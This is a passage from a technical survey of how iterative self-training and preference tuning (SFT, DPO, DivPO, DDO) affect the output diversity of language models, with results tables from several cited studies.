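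*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, a later paper by Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), relaxes the assumption of a fixed judge by letting users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. Without outside data, any output with a large enough initial advantage can come to dominate, because producing it makes users like it more. Over 20 rounds on the same ten classes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% when users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cat images came to dominate when they initially preferred cats. With 90% real data, both runs stayed close to an even mix. A model that judges itself has a similar feedback loop, though the theory describes people's tastes.

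Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data leads to the same final mix from any starting point, but the proof requires nearly all the data to come from outside. Even if users follow their preferences only moderately (a choice sharpness of 1 in the paper's notation), selected outputs can make up at most about 0.3% of the data. In their experiment, the loop was stable with 10% selected outputs and much sharper choices, well outside the range the proof covers.

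Several judges may preserve diversity without outside data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) shows this for a model trained on outputs selected by different reward functions. Suppose one judge prefers A to B by one point of reward, another prefers B by the same amount, and each selects half the training data. If the model currently writes A 90% of the time, A will make up 96% of the first judge's picks but only 77% of the second's. The next model will write A about 86% of the time, and further rounds will bring it towards an even split. Averaging the judges' scores before selection would give A and B equal scores, so the model would keep writing A 90% of the time. In the paper, diversity also fell quickly when one objective dominated.

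Using more than one model can also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed dataset among 1 to 16 models, then retrained them on their combined outputs. A single model predicted text best at the start but got worse quickly. Over ten rounds, the group of four models did best on average. However, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that when two models train on each other's outputs, selecting more of one model's data by human preference can leave that model less aligned with its users. Their loop stabilises if each model gets enough real data.

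### When training makes a model more varied

Models can also be too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with the people it is supposed to imitate. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to a prompt are the same:

$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2$$

The measure divides the model's collision probability by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means its outputs are more varied than theirs. For longer texts, the measure uses average similarity instead of exact matches.

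After SFT on answers to social surveys, four Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters all had median ratios close to 1. Three of them had started between 1.6 and 2.9. On human solutions to programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, on both sides of the human level of 1, and SFT moved them towards it.

This is expected because the gap between the human and model collision probabilities is provably at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore also match their diversity. This guarantee is weak when people's answers vary a lot. If the human collision probability is 0.05, equivalent to 20 equally common answers, a KL divergence of 0.01 still allows a model collision probability of up to 0.15, equivalent to only 6.7 answers.

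SFT therefore moves a model's diversity towards that of the training data and doesn't inherently narrow it. In an SFT round, those data are the model's own accepted answers, so even perfect imitation can't restore human variety that the model has already lost.

DPO sometimes increases diversity too. In the Olmo 3 study, it raised Instruct's embedding distance on GSM8K from 0.105 to 0.141, and slightly raised Think's on two sets of maths problems and one set of programming problems. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can partly correct an SFT model that has become too narrow. Reinforcement learning then lowered Instruct's distance on GSM8K to 0.078.

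Measured diversity also depends on how researchers count outputs. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only distinct outputs that are valid, such as programs that work. By this measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than SFT models, even though more of their valid outputs were duplicates. For example, a model that writes ten programs, of which three work and each of those uses a different method, has three useful solutions, while a model that writes nine working programs using five methods has five.

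### Choosing pairs for variety

Ordinary DPO rounds pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but choose the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample many responses to a prompt and score them.
2. Put responses with scores near the top in one group and those near the bottom in another. A threshold sets how much of the range between the best and worst scores each group covers.
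3. From the top group, take the most unusual response as the chosen one. From the bottom group, take the most typical as the rejected one.

A response can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words, or if another language model rates it as unusual. Using a common response as the rejected one should also reduce the squeezing effect.

In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a name, a birthplace and a job, in a fixed format. They treated every correctly formatted description as equally good, so the chosen response was the rarer one. They trained either on a fixed set of samples or on new samples at every step. They sampled 10,000 descriptions from each model and divided the number of different names, places and jobs by the number of valid descriptions. The last column multiplies the two percentages to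 estimate how many different values each attribute had.

| Training | Valid descriptions | Diversity | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| SFT, fixed samples | 99.6% | 17.4% | 1,740 |
| DPO, fixed samples | 99.3% | 20.4% | 2,030 |
| DivPO, fixed samples | 98.7% | 45.0% | 4,440 |
| SFT, new samples | 99.5% | 17.1% | 1,700 |
| DPO, new samples | 100.0% | 8.5% | 850 |
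| DivPO, new samples | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

SFT and fixed-sample DPO both produced a larger number of different values than the original model, and only DPO with new samples produced fewer. The percentages of different values make SFT and fixed-sample DPO look harmful because the original model had fewer than half as many valid descriptions, and a smaller sample tends to contain a higher share of different values.

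This experiment is one of the few direct comparisons of SFT and DPO with continually updated samples. New samples made almost no difference to diversity under SFT but cut it by more than half under DPO. However, the experiment used only one prompt and drew new samples at every step rather than once per round. DivPO did best with new samples, so updating them doesn't necessarily reduce diversity if the preference pairs favour rare answers.

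The loss in quality is clearer for stories. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models to suggest keywords for a title, then had the original Llama write a paragraph from each set of keywords. They counted the distinct words across 16 stories per title and scored the stories with a reward model.

| Training of the keyword model | Different words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 766 | 0.1609 |
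| SFT | 704 | 0.1633 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, threshold 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, threshold 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, threshold 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

Compared with DPO, the 10% threshold gave 4% more words and a 0.8% lower score, and the 50% threshold gave 30% more words and a 6.7% lower score. For the keywords themselves, the 30% threshold gave 74.6% more diversity and 6.4% lower quality than DPO.

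Looking for unusual responses also risks selecting bad ones that the judge has overrated. *DIVE* (2025), which applies a similar idea to iterative self-improvement, removes extreme outliers before selecting a varied set. It also found that variety among the examples selected for preference training mattered more than variety among all the samples.

### Rewarding several ways to succeed

DivPO still ranks one response above another even when both are good. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces DDO, which trains on pairs of successful attempts without preferring either one. DDO is for agents that solve a task in several steps, such as finding a product in an online shop.

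The method starts with a successful attempt and returns to a point partway through it. An expert model tries other actions from there and continues each attempt to the end, so the data show which alternatives also succeed. DDO then sets a target for how the model should divide its probability among the successful actions:

$$q(j) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

The target keeps the reference model's proportions when $\alpha$ is 1 and makes all the successful actions equally likely when $\alpha$ is 0. Ko and colleagues mostly used 0.5. At that value, if one successful action is four times as likely as another under the reference model, it is twice as likely under the target. The loss moves the model towards the target's ratio for pairs of successful actions and treats a success and a failure as an ordinary DPO pair.

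Qwen3-1.7B was trained on two puzzle games and a simulated shop, starting with SFT on successful attempts. The table shows averages over the three tasks. Coverage is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

| Training | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| SFT, then DivPO (two versions) | 0.67 and 0.69 | 0.32 and 0.33 |
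| SFT, then DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 |

DPO raised success slightly but reduced the number of strategies, and DivPO did little better. DDO increased both, and it also did better than further SFT on the same successful actions. In the two games, DDO reached a coverage of 0.50 and a success rate of 0.96, compared with 0.44 and 0.64 for the further SFT.

Sampling at a higher temperature is an easier way to get some of this benefit. Raising DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased coverage from 0.31 to 0.39 and lowered success only from 0.68 to 0.67, although Ko and colleagues describe this as trading success for coverage. DDO's clearer advantage is its higher success rate.

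The main difficulty with DDO is collecting the data. It needs a task that the developer can restart from the middle, and the expert model in these experiments had 122 billion parameters. Using an expert model makes the experiment less like self-training, where the alternatives would come from the model itself. Ko and colleagues also ran only one round.

### Broader SFT data between rounds

Olmo 3's Instruct line suggests another remedy, which is to run SFT on varied data after training has narrowed the model's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing this data from several models that were trained differently. The theory of retraining on selected outputs supports using outside data in every round, because that data keeps rare answers from disappearing.

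An SFT stage on varied data between DPO rounds could lower quality, however. When Wang and colleagues alternated stages of DPO with SFT on fixed demonstrations, each SFT stage after the first brought the win rate back to about 5%. The data would have to be good as well as varied, and mixing a small share of it into each round may be safer than running a full stage between rounds. None of these studies measured how much diversity such a stage would restore or how much it would reduce accuracy.

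Developers could also change the SFT loss. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* found that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently narrows its output, while giving more weight to uncertain tokens broadens it. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes tempered focal loss (TOFU) and reports that it led to more varied creative writing from a Mistral model than the ordinary SFT loss did. Changing the loss could help in SFT rounds, where the model already predicts many of the training tokens confidently, but it can't bring back answers that no longer appear in the samples.
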